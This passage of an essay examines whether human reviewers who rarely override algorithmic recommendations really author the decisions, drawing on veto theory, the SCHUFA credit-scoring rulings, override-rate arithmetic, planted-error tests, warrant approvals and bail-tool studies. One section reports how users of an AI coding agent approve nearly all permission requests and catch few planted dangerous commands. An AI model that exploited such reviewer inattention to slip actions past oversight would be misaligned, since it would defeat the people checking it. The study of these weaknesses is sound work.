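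The political scientist David Primo showed that sending proposals back for a better one doesn't help a reviewer when both sides know each other's preferences, a result that Cameron and McCarty describe. The magistrate will accept 80 in the last round, so the agency has no reason to offer less in any earlier round. Sending proposals back can help when the agency is still learning what the magistrate will accept.

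Most of the evidence about anticipated reactions concerns US presidents. *Presidential Vetoes in the Early Republic* (McCarty 2002) notes that scholars generally believe a veto threat influences legislation, even when it is implicit. Charles Cameron tested several predictions about veto threats on data from the Truman through Clinton administrations, and Cameron and McCarty report strong support for them. They also describe a study by Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins, who found that the veto gives presidents considerable power over federal spending when they want to spend less than Congress does, but much less power when they want to spend more.

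Because of that asymmetry, a reviewer's veto may restrain a tool that is too harsh but not one that is too lenient. Suppose the magistrate still wants 50 and the fallback is still 20, but the agency now wants only 30. It proposes 30, and the magistrate accepts because refusing would make supervision even lighter. The agency would have chosen 30 even without the magistrate's veto. A defender who relies on anticipated reactions therefore has to show that the veto pushes proposals in the right direction.

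The British monarch has a veto that no longer influences legislation. A bill becomes an Act of Parliament only with the monarch's agreement, which the monarch has the right to refuse. According to UK Parliament's *Royal Assent*, the last refusal was in 1708, and assent is now a formality. Ministers don't soften a tax bill because the king might refuse to sign it, and if Parliament abolished royal assent, its later Acts would presumably be much the same. Yet by the plain veto criterion, British monarchs have authored every Act for more than three centuries.

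A defender might reply that the convention against refusing is so strong that the monarch doesn't really have a veto. This is a sensible view of the king, but it abandons the plain criterion, which required only the authority to refuse and a working means of doing so. Such conventions mattered greatly in American history too. Some scholars argue that early presidents felt free to veto bills only to protect the Constitution. If so, Cameron and McCarty would expect Congress to have passed more laws that presidents disliked before that norm broke down than afterwards, although the president's legal power was the same.

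### What an AI recommender is adjusted to

A president and a king who never veto a bill have the same record, but the president can still influence legislation if lawmakers draft bills to avoid a veto, while a king whom no one expects to refuse has no such influence. Similarly, a reviewer who never rejects an AI system's recommendations can claim to have shaped them only if they were drafted with a possible refusal in mind.

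Many risk tools can't adjust their recommendations to anticipated reactions. A tool that computes a score from a defendant's age and criminal record produces the same score whichever magistrate is on duty, and would do so even if magistrates had no veto. An unused veto therefore hasn't shaped the tool's recommendations. A magistrate who judged each case carefully may still be the author, but anticipated reactions don't support that claim.

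However, the people who run the tool can anticipate how magistrates will react. Suppose that magistrates refuse half of the tool's recommendations of house arrest for shoplifters during its first month, and the agency changes the settings in response. A year later nobody refuses anything, but the recommendations now partly reflect the magistrates' judgment. This is the best case for saying that a rarely used veto still matters, and it requires someone to have looked at the refusals and acted on them.

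That person's goal also matters. The agency could adjust the tool to recommend what magistrates would endorse after reading the whole file with enough time and all the options in front of them, which in the example is 50. Or it could adjust the tool to recommend whatever magistrates will accept, which is anything from 20 to 80. Magistrates would never override either tool, though one might recommend weekly meetings and the other something close to house arrest.

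A vendor could end up with the second kind of tool without meaning to. If its engineers only try to reduce refusals, 50 and 80 look equally good in their data, because magistrates approve both. Some other pressure will then determine which one the tool recommends. The vendor may fear headlines about a released defendant who commits a murder, or it may also sell ankle monitors. Engineers who reward approval could also find that magistrates accept more recommendations when the screen displays a red warning, or late in the afternoon. Using these patterns would lower the override rate without bringing the recommendations any closer to what magistrates think is right.

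To build the first kind of tool, the vendor needs different information, such as magistrates' considered decisions on old cases, made before they see any recommendation. It could then adjust the tool until its recommendations match those decisions. Such a tool resembles an experienced clerk who drafts orders the way the judge would write them. Approving its recommendations comes much closer to authorship, though a tool adjusted to the average of forty magistrates may still be a poor guide to what this magistrate thinks.

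The tool has no ideal point, so the 90 in the example must come from someone. A model might estimate that a defendant has a 31 percent chance of missing court, but this becomes a recommendation only when somebody decides that 30 percent is enough for strict supervision. The proposer is whoever sets that threshold and writes the list of options, usually a vendor or an agency. If the agency also decides what happens after a refusal, it has more power than the proposer in Romer and Rosenthal's model, who had to accept the fallback set by law. Sometimes nobody makes a real choice, as when an engineer copies the threshold from a previous customer and the agency never asks about it. The threshold may then have no real author, but that doesn't make the magistrate its author, as with the hiker and the boulder.

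### The SCHUFA judgment

In December 2023 a court answered a practical version of this question. SCHUFA, a private German company, sells credit scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics. A woman called OQ in the court papers failed to get a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

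OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who sided with SCHUFA. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The case, C-634/21, concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically, but a lender could always refuse to follow one. If only the lender decided, the score was just preparation and Article 22 did not cover it.

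The CJEU (2023) ruled that producing a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low. A score with such a "determining role" significantly affects the applicant, regardless of who sends the rejection letter.

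The court also worried that applicants would have a right to an explanation but no way to get one. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, because SCHUFA would not be the decision-maker. The lender might have to explain its refusal but generally couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Under the court's reading, the GDPR prohibits such scoring unless the person explicitly consents, a contract with them requires it, or a law authorizes it with suitable safeguards.

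SCHUFA had in effect offered the veto criterion as a defense, and the court did not accept it. The score counted as a decision even though the lender had the power to say yes. But the judgment supports only a limited conclusion about authorship. The court was interpreting a law that protects people from automated processing, and it chose its reading partly because the alternative would have left them without a remedy. It also took the facts as given. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the claim that lenders "draw strongly" on the scores came from the referring court's description.

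Treating SCHUFA as the author is also difficult because the company supplies a probability, while the bank may choose the cutoff below which it will not lend. A bank that set the cutoff by studying its past losses has made its own policy, much like the magistrate who tested the tool on 300 old cases. The court didn't have to choose between SCHUFA and the bank, because its ruling allows the score to be a decision without denying that the bank also makes one.

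### How courts and legislators have used the test

The CJEU left national courts to work out when a score plays a determining role, and PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes how German courts soon disagreed. The regional court in Leipzig thought an abstract risk of decisive influence was enough. The regional court in Bayreuth presumed decisive influence because of SCHUFA's central place in the credit market, but let the company try to prove otherwise. Higher courts in Nuremberg and Munich wanted specific proof that the score had determined the decision in the claimant's own case. The Munich court (OLG München) later reasoned in its *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025* (2025) that Article 22 protects people from being subjected to an automated decision, not from the mere calculation of a probability.

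The higher courts also cited laws that require lenders to consider income and assets. Those laws are weak evidence of what happened in any given case, since a lender with that duty can still reject an application on the score alone.

Proof was hard to obtain because applicants can't see what happens inside a bank. Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed that problem on October 21, 2026, in four parallel cases against SCHUFA. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one claimant who had received a table of his scores. For inquiries from the same bank, the estimated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 percent, and SCHUFA did not explain why in its letter. A higher court in Dresden had ordered the company to disclose more about its weighting. According to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), the federal court partly overturned the Dresden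 rulings and sent the cases back.

The decision helped both sides. If SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows shortly afterwards, courts must now presume that the score caused it. The lawyer Beata Hubrig calls this a lightning-and-thunder rule in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026). But people have no general right to learn how SCHUFA weighs their data until a score has harmed them. Hubrig criticizes this because it prevents them from checking the system beforehand.

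Under this approach, whether SCHUFA made a decision depends, oddly, on what someone else did afterwards. A low score is just information if the bank examines the applicant's income and savings and lends anyway, but it is a decision if the bank rejects the applicant because of it. That fits the idea that a reviewer can make a decision their own by judging the case, and that the formal power to judge it isn't enough. The new presumption is a cruder test, since a bank employee might think hard about an application and still reject it within the hour. SCHUFA would then have to show that the score didn't determine the outcome.

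In Austria, a man applied online to an energy supplier, which confirmed his contract and then rejected him about a minute later. datenschutz-notizen's *Automated Credit Scoring Under Scrutiny in Europe* reports that the Austrian data protection authority reconstructed the process in 2025 and found no human involvement in the rejection. The authority held that the credit agency KSV1870 had made an automated decision by producing his credit score, and that the supplier had made another by acting on it. It accepted the supplier's decision as necessary for entering into a contract but found no such justification for KSV1870's, so it barred the agency from scoring the man for automated decisions without his consent. In June 2026, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), restated the underlying test, under which profiling counts as a decision if it decisively guides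 what a third party does.

OQ's case eventually went back to the court in Wiesbaden. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the court rejected the Hesse commissioner's view that SCHUFA had already told OQ enough. The court relied on another CJEU ruling, from February 2025, about how much people are entitled to know.

PayTechLaw advises lenders who don't want the score to play a determining role to show that they assessed the whole application and gave the score only a supporting role, which may include documenting human involvement. An employee who weighs the applicant's income against the score would satisfy the purpose of that advice, but one who clicks "reviewed" on 400 rejections a day would produce the same paperwork. The value of the test therefore depends on whether courts examine the quality of the review.

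Germany's old scoring provision regulated the *use* of a score, and the Wiesbaden court doubted whether it could authorize creating one. A new provision, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on November 20, 2026. It is meant to give scoring the specific legal basis that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The industry association Bitkom (2026) welcomed that aim but said the draft still did not provide legal certainty, and it objected to the draft's complete ban on using address data. German law now sets conditions on scoring itself, rather than treating it as acceptable because the lender is free to disagree with the score.

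## What an override rate can and cannot show

A court assessing how carefully someone reviews recommendations will probably start with the override rate, because anyone can calculate it from the records. But a reviewer who agrees with 95 percent of recommendations may simply have a good tool. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took account of this in early guidance on automated decisions. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted organizations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI system and couldn't show they had genuinely assessed its output.

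### Catch rate and false override rate

Reviewers override both bad recommendations and good ones, and the override rate lumps these together. The catch rate is the share of bad recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and the false override rate is the share of good ones. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are bad, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate, then:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

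Suppose that 50 (5 percent) of the magistrate's 1,000 recommendations are bad and the other 950 are good. Suppose also that jail and release are the only options, so every override either corrects a bad recommendation or replaces a good one with a bad decision.

Reviewer A catches 40 of the 50 bad recommendations and wrongly overrides 10 of the 950 good ones. Reviewer B never opens a file and overrides 5 percent of recommendations at random. On average, B catches two or three of the bad ones and wrongly overrides 47 or 48 of the good ones. Reviewer C distrusts the tool and overrides 300 recommendations, including all 50 bad ones.

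| Reviewer | Bad recommendations caught, of 50 | Good recommendations overridden, of 950 | Total overrides | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| B | 2.5 on average | 47.5 on average | 50 | 95 on average |
| C | 50 | 250 | 300 | 250 |
| Nobody intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

A and B have the same override rate, but A removes more than half of the tool's errors, while B nearly doubles the number of errors. C has by far the highest override rate and catches all of the tool's errors, yet it leaves the largest number of wrong decisions.

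B also shows that someone can rubber-stamp recommendations while regularly refusing some. B's catch rate and false override rate are both 5 percent, so B is as likely to approve a bad recommendation as a good one, and would have approved 950 even if all of them had been bad. A differs from B because A's catch rate, 80 percent, is far higher than A's false override rate, about 1 percent.

Even someone who knew that 5 percent of recommendations were bad could not work out the catch rate from an override rate of 5 percent. The formula becomes *c* = 1 − 19*f*, so the reviewer might catch every bad recommendation and never override a good one, or catch none and override 5.3 percent of the good ones. In practice, people usually don't know *e* either. Bail judges with equal override rates can differ greatly in skill, and a doctor who dismisses most medication alerts may be careless or may have a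 system that produces mostly useless alerts.

A reviewer reduces the number of wrong decisions only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. When 5 percent of recommendations are bad, the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to override a bad one as a good one. When 1 percent are bad, the ratio has to exceed 99. A's ratio is 76, which is well above the first threshold but below the second, so a careful reviewer can start to do slight harm because the tool has improved. In 1,000 recommendations from the better tool, A would catch 8 of the 10 bad ones but wrongly override about 10 of the 990 good ones, leaving about 12 wrong decisions instead of 10.

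These calculations treat a wrongful jailing and a wrongful release as equally serious, which few magistrates would accept. They also work only when there are two options. With more, as when a clinician rejects one drug and has to choose another, a high catch rate would not guarantee good decisions.

### Whose standards make a recommendation bad

People also override because they weigh the stakes differently. Suppose the tool recommends detaining anyone with more than a 30 percent chance of missing court, but the magistrate thinks jail is justified only above 50 percent. If the magistrate releases someone at 35 percent, an evaluator using the agency's threshold would count a false override and might conclude that the magistrate had poor judgment. But the recommendation was bad by the magistrate's own standards, so for the purposes of authorship the override is a catch.

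Using outcomes as the standard creates a similar problem. If the released defendant misses court, that doesn't show the magistrate misjudged the case, since someone with a 35 percent chance of missing court will sometimes miss it.

The Spanish region of Catalonia uses a tool called RisCanvi to predict whether prisoners will reoffend, and staff either validate or modify its assessment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that staff agree with the tool 96.8 percent of the time, although only 18 percent of its predictions that a prisoner will reoffend prove correct. The agreement rate alone can't show whether staff are rubber-stamping the assessments. They may be, but an official who believes that an 18 percent chance of a serious crime justifies caution could examine every file and still agree with nearly every warning.

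Agreement can also hide whether the system changed anyone's mind. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues applied a set of measures to four medical studies involving 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Agreement between clinicians and AI reached 81 percent, but the AI's effect on the quality of their decisions varied considerably. They argue that counting how often people agree with AI, or even how often they switch to its answer, isn't enough, since a switch can replace a right answer with a wrong one. A useful first step would be for the magistrate to write down a provisional decision before seeing the tool's recommendation. That would separate the approvals where the two had already agreed from those where the magistrate switched to the tool's recommendation.

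### Frequent adjustments that made predictions worse

An experiment in Switzerland shows that people can intervene often without improving the results. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, many of them students at a technical university, to predict how American high school students had ranked on a national math test. Each participant saw 20 short profiles listing facts such as the student's favorite subject and family background. For each block of five profiles, participants chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them both sources were equally accurate on average, and selected estimates that were nearly identical across the two.

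One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other could change it and was usually, but not always, assigned the source it had asked for. Participants who could not change the estimate chose the model 66 percent of the time. Letting people adjust it raised that share by 7 percentage points. It also made them more confident in the predictions they submitted, at an average of 48 out of 100 compared with 41.

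However, their predictions got slightly worse, with the average error rising from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points. Participants changed 63 percent of the estimates, even though they could have accepted the number already filled in on the screen. They changed 60 percent of the estimates that Sele and Chugunova classed as large errors (the least accurate quarter, at least 26 points off) and 64 percent of the rest. Participants' changes to the large errors were also smaller, averaging 9.6 points compared with 11.3.

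In the formula, *e* is 25 percent, *c* is 60 percent and *f* is 64 percent, which gives the overall rate of 63 percent. The study matches the magistrate's case only loosely, because an estimate that was 15 points off could also be improved, and participants could change an estimate by a single point. But a reader who knew only that participants had changed 63 percent of the estimates would have thought the participants vigilant.

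The loss of accuracy was small, and the participants were not experts. They knew nothing about the students that the model didn't know, whereas a magistrate hears the defendant speak. They also never learned whether their predictions were right, so they had no chance to improve. The experiment therefore doesn't show that adjustments generally do harm, but it does show that people can feel more confident because they can intervene, even when they do it badly.

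### What a run without overrides proves

Suppose that 1 percent of recommendations are bad and a magistrate approves 300 in a row. On average, 300 recommendations include three bad ones. If this run had exactly three and the magistrate missed them all, the catch rate could still be fairly high. A magistrate who catches 63 percent of bad recommendations has a 37 percent chance of missing each one and about a 5 percent chance (0.37³) of missing all three. Statisticians usually reject a hypothesis only if the result would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring under it, so we can't rule out a catch rate of 63 percent.

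In practice we don't know that exactly three of the 300 recommendations were bad. The chance that none were is 0.99³⁰⁰, also about 5 percent, and in that case even a perfect reviewer would have had nothing to override. When the tool is this good, a run of 300 approvals is therefore very weak evidence of either rubber-stamping or careful review.

More cases would help, but bad recommendations accumulate slowly. At 1,000 recommendations a year, the magistrate would see about 30 bad ones in three years, and someone would still have to identify them.

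### Planted errors

A quicker method is to make some recommendations wrong on purpose and see whether the reviewer stops them. If a reviewer misses all of 30 planted errors, their catch rate is very probably below 10 percent, because someone with a catch rate of 10 percent would miss all 30 only about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰). By the same arithmetic, a reviewer who catches all 30 very probably has a catch rate above 90 percent.

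Airports use this method to test baggage screeners. In threat image projection, software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener presses a button to report the threat, they learn that it was fictional. If they let the bag through, they get a message about the miss. Managers know how many threats they planted, so they can calculate each screener's catch rate.

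The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit guide, tells organizations to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, and the reason. It also lists as an option "mystery shopping exercises", in which the organization deliberately supplies misleading information to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful.

Planted errors are harder to design for a magistrate than for a baggage screener. Everyone agrees that a gun in a suitcase is a threat, but a planted recommendation has to be wrong by the magistrate's own standards. The court could take old cases that the magistrate decided without the tool, change the names and attach the opposite recommendation. The test would be imperfect because magistrates don't always agree with their own past decisions. If the magistrate approved a planted recommendation, the court would also need to intercept it before someone went to jail because of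 it.

The difficulty of the planted errors matters too. If they are all absurd, a magistrate who stops only absurd recommendations will catch them all. The catch rate is also not enough by itself, because a magistrate who refused everything would catch all 30 errors. The court also has to check how often magistrates refuse recommendations that match their own earlier decisions.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

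When errors are rare, the catch rate is hard to measure and may also be lower. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original laboratory finding, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it also affects trained radiologists and US airport screeners, and that drivers notice road hazards less often when hazards are rare.

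Eye-tracking research explains some of the misses. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look directly at fewer of the objects in each image and are quicker to answer that nothing is there.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. The results strongly suggest that people demand more evidence before reporting a target. Their threshold shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from harmless objects showed no reliable change. The true shift may be smaller, because the analysis could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, and smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

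A reviewer whose threshold for overriding rises will override fewer bad recommendations and fewer good ones. If the same thing happens in courts, the magistrate's override rate will fall as the tool improves, both because there are fewer bad recommendations and because the magistrate is more reluctant to call one bad. This need not increase the total number of misses. With Wolfe's figures, 1,000 images would contain 500 targets and 35 misses in the common condition, but only 10 targets and 3 misses in the rare one. However, the reviewer would miss a larger share of the targets in the rare condition, 30% rather than 7%.

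Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shifted more when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. A magistrate seldom gets such feedback, and a detained defendant cannot show that they would have turned up in court. Some studies of sorting tasks without feedback have found the opposite effect, in which people broaden what they count as a target as real targets become scarce. A magistrate with a very good tool might then start finding fault with recommendations they would once have accepted. Most of this evidence comes from searching images, and it is uncertain how far it applies to reading case files.

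Planting errors makes errors more common, which may make the magistrate more alert and change the catch rate the test is meant to measure. Adding 30 planted errors to 300 recommendations raises the share of bad ones from 1 percent to about 10 percent. To keep the share near 2 percent, the court would have to spread those 30 over about 3,000 recommendations, which is three years of work. Testing many magistrates at once would be faster, but it would give an average for the court instead of a catch rate for each magistrate.

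The extra alertness would be welcome if it lasted, and Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback made people more willing to report targets afterwards. Results from other remedies have been less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting planted cases did not improve detection over having images screened twice. A court that keeps planting errors can claim the catch rate it measures under those conditions, but it can't assume that the rate will stay the same once the planting stops.

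### How US judges approve search warrants

Reviewers also approve almost everything in settings without AI. American police usually need a judge's warrant to search a home or a phone. An officer submits a sworn statement (an affidavit), and the judge decides whether it shows probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) examined 33,465 warrant applications that officers filed through Utah's electronic system between March 2017 and January 2020.

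Judges approved 93 percent of applications on first submission and 98 percent eventually, excluding those that officers withdrew. The median review took three minutes, and judges finished one in ten within a minute. Reviews were also quick before electronic warrants. In 84 warrant proceedings observed for a study published in 1985, the median was two minutes and twelve seconds.

These approval rates could reflect good applications or poor review. Officers learn what judges want and may rarely submit a weak case. If 7 percent of first applications were bad, judges who refused 7 percent might have caught all of them. If 30 percent were bad, the same judges could have caught at most about 23 percent of the bad ones. De Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of application quality across their dataset, so they can't say which case is closer to the truth.

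They consider whether judges might, like Reviewer B, refuse applications at random to keep officers honest, but find this implausible. The review times support this view. The median refusal took almost seven minutes, compared with less than three for an approval. Someone refusing at random would have no reason to study those applications for longer, although judges may have spent some of the extra time writing up the refusal.

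The approval times are also the best reason for concern. The median affidavit for an approved warrant was 979 words, so a judge who spent the median approval time on it would have to read about 345 words a minute and decide immediately. De Figueiredo and colleagues estimate that judges skimmed or only partly read at least half of the affidavits they approved. The basic pattern remained when they removed standard wording, near-duplicate applications and resubmissions from the analysis. They also read a random sample of approved warrants and found some that were unconstitutionally vague and others in which the judge had missed important errors.

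Within the same district, some judges approved nearly every application, while others approved less than 80 percent. De Figueiredo and colleagues take this as evidence that the average judge isn't rubber-stamping, but approval rates would also vary if each judge refused a different share at random. Police officers also described holding back applications until a more favorable judge came on duty, so a lenient judge may receive weaker applications than a strict one. That would make an approval rate near 100 percent more worrying than it looks.

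The study's reading times and sampled files give some reason to doubt that Utah's judges authored every search they approved. Their 98 percent approval rate alone would have left the question open. Anyone who thinks that such a rate disqualifies a reviewer of AI recommendations would have to say the same about the judges.

### How programmers approve the actions of coding agents

Developers of AI systems have begun to publish similar figures. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 percent of these requests. By August 2026, the company reported 97 percent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

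Anthropic suggests that many users click "approve" by reflex. The 97 percent figure doesn't establish this, because most requests are probably for routine commands that deserve approval. The rise from 93 percent may reflect a better agent or less careful users.

Users can also change which requests get counted. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that approve some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. Someone who approves all the harmless commands in advance will approve a smaller share of the remaining requests, even if they are no more careful than before.

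The same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. Anthropic interprets this as closer scrutiny, which is plausible, since a plan describes the whole job in terms the user has opinions about. But plans may also be wrong more often than single commands, or users may reject a reasonable plan to ask for changes. The formula is consistent with any of these explanations.

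Anthropic also ran a planted-error test, which is much more informative. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because the test changed only the text on the screen. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command.

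About 17 percent of testers caught a planted command that came early in a session, and about 5 percent caught one that came after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures describe different people. The drop fits the idea that repeated approval becomes a habit, but testers who reached their fiftieth request may have been faster and less careful from the start.

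Anthropic was using these results to justify replacing most human approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose than a programmer whose own files are at risk, so real users may catch more dangerous commands. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and people would probably catch fewer of the subtle ones.

The test results don't include how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused about 3 percent of them, the rate at which ordinary users reject requests, they were only four or five times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a routine one. That would be a poor record for a magistrate. It would be less damning for a programmer, who loses a few seconds by refusing a harmless command but might lose a database by approving a dangerous one.

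The results also don't show whether any particular tester was paying attention. A catch rate of 13.6 percent could mean that about one tester in seven read every request and the rest read none, or that every tester read about one request in seven. A minority of testers would have had an effective veto throughout the session in the first case, but nobody would have in the second. Anthropic would have had to plant several dangerous commands in each session to find out which was true.

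## How often judges and detention officers override risk scores

Most of the evidence about judges comes from court records rather than experiments with planted errors. The records are useful because they show whether released defendants stayed out of trouble and came to court, and because some courts assign judges to cases almost at random. Studies of American courts find that judges override risk tools often, though not always well. Immigration officers with a similar tool almost never overrode it when it recommended detention.

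### What a bail judge sees

A typical risk tool adds up points for a few recorded facts, mostly about age and criminal history, and turns the total into a score and a recommendation. In *Man and Machine*, a review of this research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note that most tools now in use rely on older statistical methods, not machine learning. They cite a survey of six pretrial tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure of how well a tool separates people who will get into trouble from people who won't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, so these tools make many errors for a reviewer to correct.

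*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city. For each defendant, the judge receives a report that rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. The tool recommends detention if the new-arrest score is 6 and release if it is lower, sometimes with regular check-ins. The report lists the facts behind the scores and others that the tool does not use, such as details of the charges, the defendant's address and whether they have a telephone. A pretrial officer can add concerns, for example that the defendant may threaten a witness.

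The city's judges usually decide from this report before the hearing. The defendant appears by video from jail, the judge seldom asks a question, and the hearing generally lasts less than five minutes. These judges therefore know less about a defendant than a magistrate who listens to one in court, but they still know several things the tool doesn't use.

### Frequent overrides that mostly made things worse

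The study covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges overrode 18 percent of recommendations overall, including 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain. The tool recommended detention in only about a sixth of cases, but those cases accounted for nearly half of the overrides. Judges still took the tool into account, since release rates fell by about 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

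Some of the 12 percent may not have been deliberate. Angelova and colleagues counted defendants as detained if they failed to pay the bail the judge had set, so a judge who expected the defendant to pay would still be counted as overriding a recommendation to release.

A judge might override the tool simply because they want to release more or fewer people than its designers did. To separate that preference from skill, the study compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, the algorithm also releases 80, choosing those with the lowest scores. A judge who trusts the tool's ranking but prefers a different cutoff would release the same 80 and get the same results. If the judge chooses a different 80, comparing the two groups' records of missed court dates and new arrests shows whose ranking was better.

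Nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. But defendants arrested at the same time and place got whichever judge was on duty, so the judges saw similar mixes of people. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. Angelova and colleagues extrapolated from the judges with high release rates to estimate what would have happened if the court had released everyone below that score.

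They estimated that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have at the same release rates, and that 69 percent did worse than choosing at random. The second estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points compared with 6 for the first. On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. Of the people they released, 15.9 percent missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if every defendant had been released. The judges detained thousands of people, yet the group they released was slightly riskier than defendants as a whole.

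The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues report the same percentages in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies* and again describe most judges' overrides as no better than random.

Skilled and unskilled judges overrode the tool at similar rates, at similar risk scores, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts available to the tool. A judge's override rate therefore didn't indicate skill. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree didn't predict skill either. Only a past career in law enforcement did, and judges who had one were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the skilled group.

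The two groups differed in how they used information from outside the tool. Less skilled judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted risk well. They were more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult, although that accusation did predict risk. They also overreacted to other defendants' cases. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the less skilled judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the skilled judges' rate barely changed.

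When a judge detains someone because of a mistaken belief about people from out of state, the decision is still the judge's own, even though a lottery would have made better decisions than these judges did. Unlike Reviewer B in the previous section, who overrode at random without opening a file, the judges had views about which defendants were risky, and their performance in the first half of the period helped predict their performance in the second.

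Whether these judges had an effective veto depends on what we count as their standards. If a judge's standard was "detain people with no local address", the judge applied it faithfully. But if it was the legal standard, to detain people likely to miss court or be arrested, then many of the overrides replaced a good recommendation with a bad decision by the judge's own standard. The legal standard seems the better description, since a judge who learned that out-of-state defendants were no riskier than others would presumably want to stop detaining them for living out of state. Such a judge authors the overrides but is poor at stopping bad recommendations.

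### What happens when judges don't see the score

Court records can't show how often a judge who approved a tool's recommendation would have made the same decision without it. A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, offers a way to find out. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses the trial to examine the Public Safety Assessment, which recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, with no deposit required for the latter. The researchers computed the recommendation in every case but showed it to the judge in only a random selection.

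In the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues, judges' decisions differed from the tool's recommendation in 284 of 943 cases (30 percent) when they did not see it, and in 232 of 948 (24.5 percent) when they did. Judges therefore agreed with the tool about 70 percent of the time without seeing its recommendation, and seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.

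Of the 716 decisions that matched a recommendation the judge had seen, all but about 53 would probably have matched anyway. The 53 is a net figure, because seeing the recommendation may have moved some judges toward it and others away from it. A judge might also have deferred without thinking, even if thinking would have led to the same decision. But the same judges refused 48 percent of the recommendations for cash bail, which is unlikely if they were approving whatever they received. The trial is good evidence that most of their approvals reflected their own views.

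Seeing the recommendation didn't make the judges' decisions measurably more accurate. The tool alone would have done worse than the judges, mainly by recommending cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. So the judges in Wisconsin improved on their tool by disagreeing with it, while most of those in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their tool when they overrode it. The two studies used different tools and methods, which may explain some of the contrast, but the override rates, 24.5 percent in one place and 18 percent in the other, don't explain it.

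### Judges with aims the tool doesn't share

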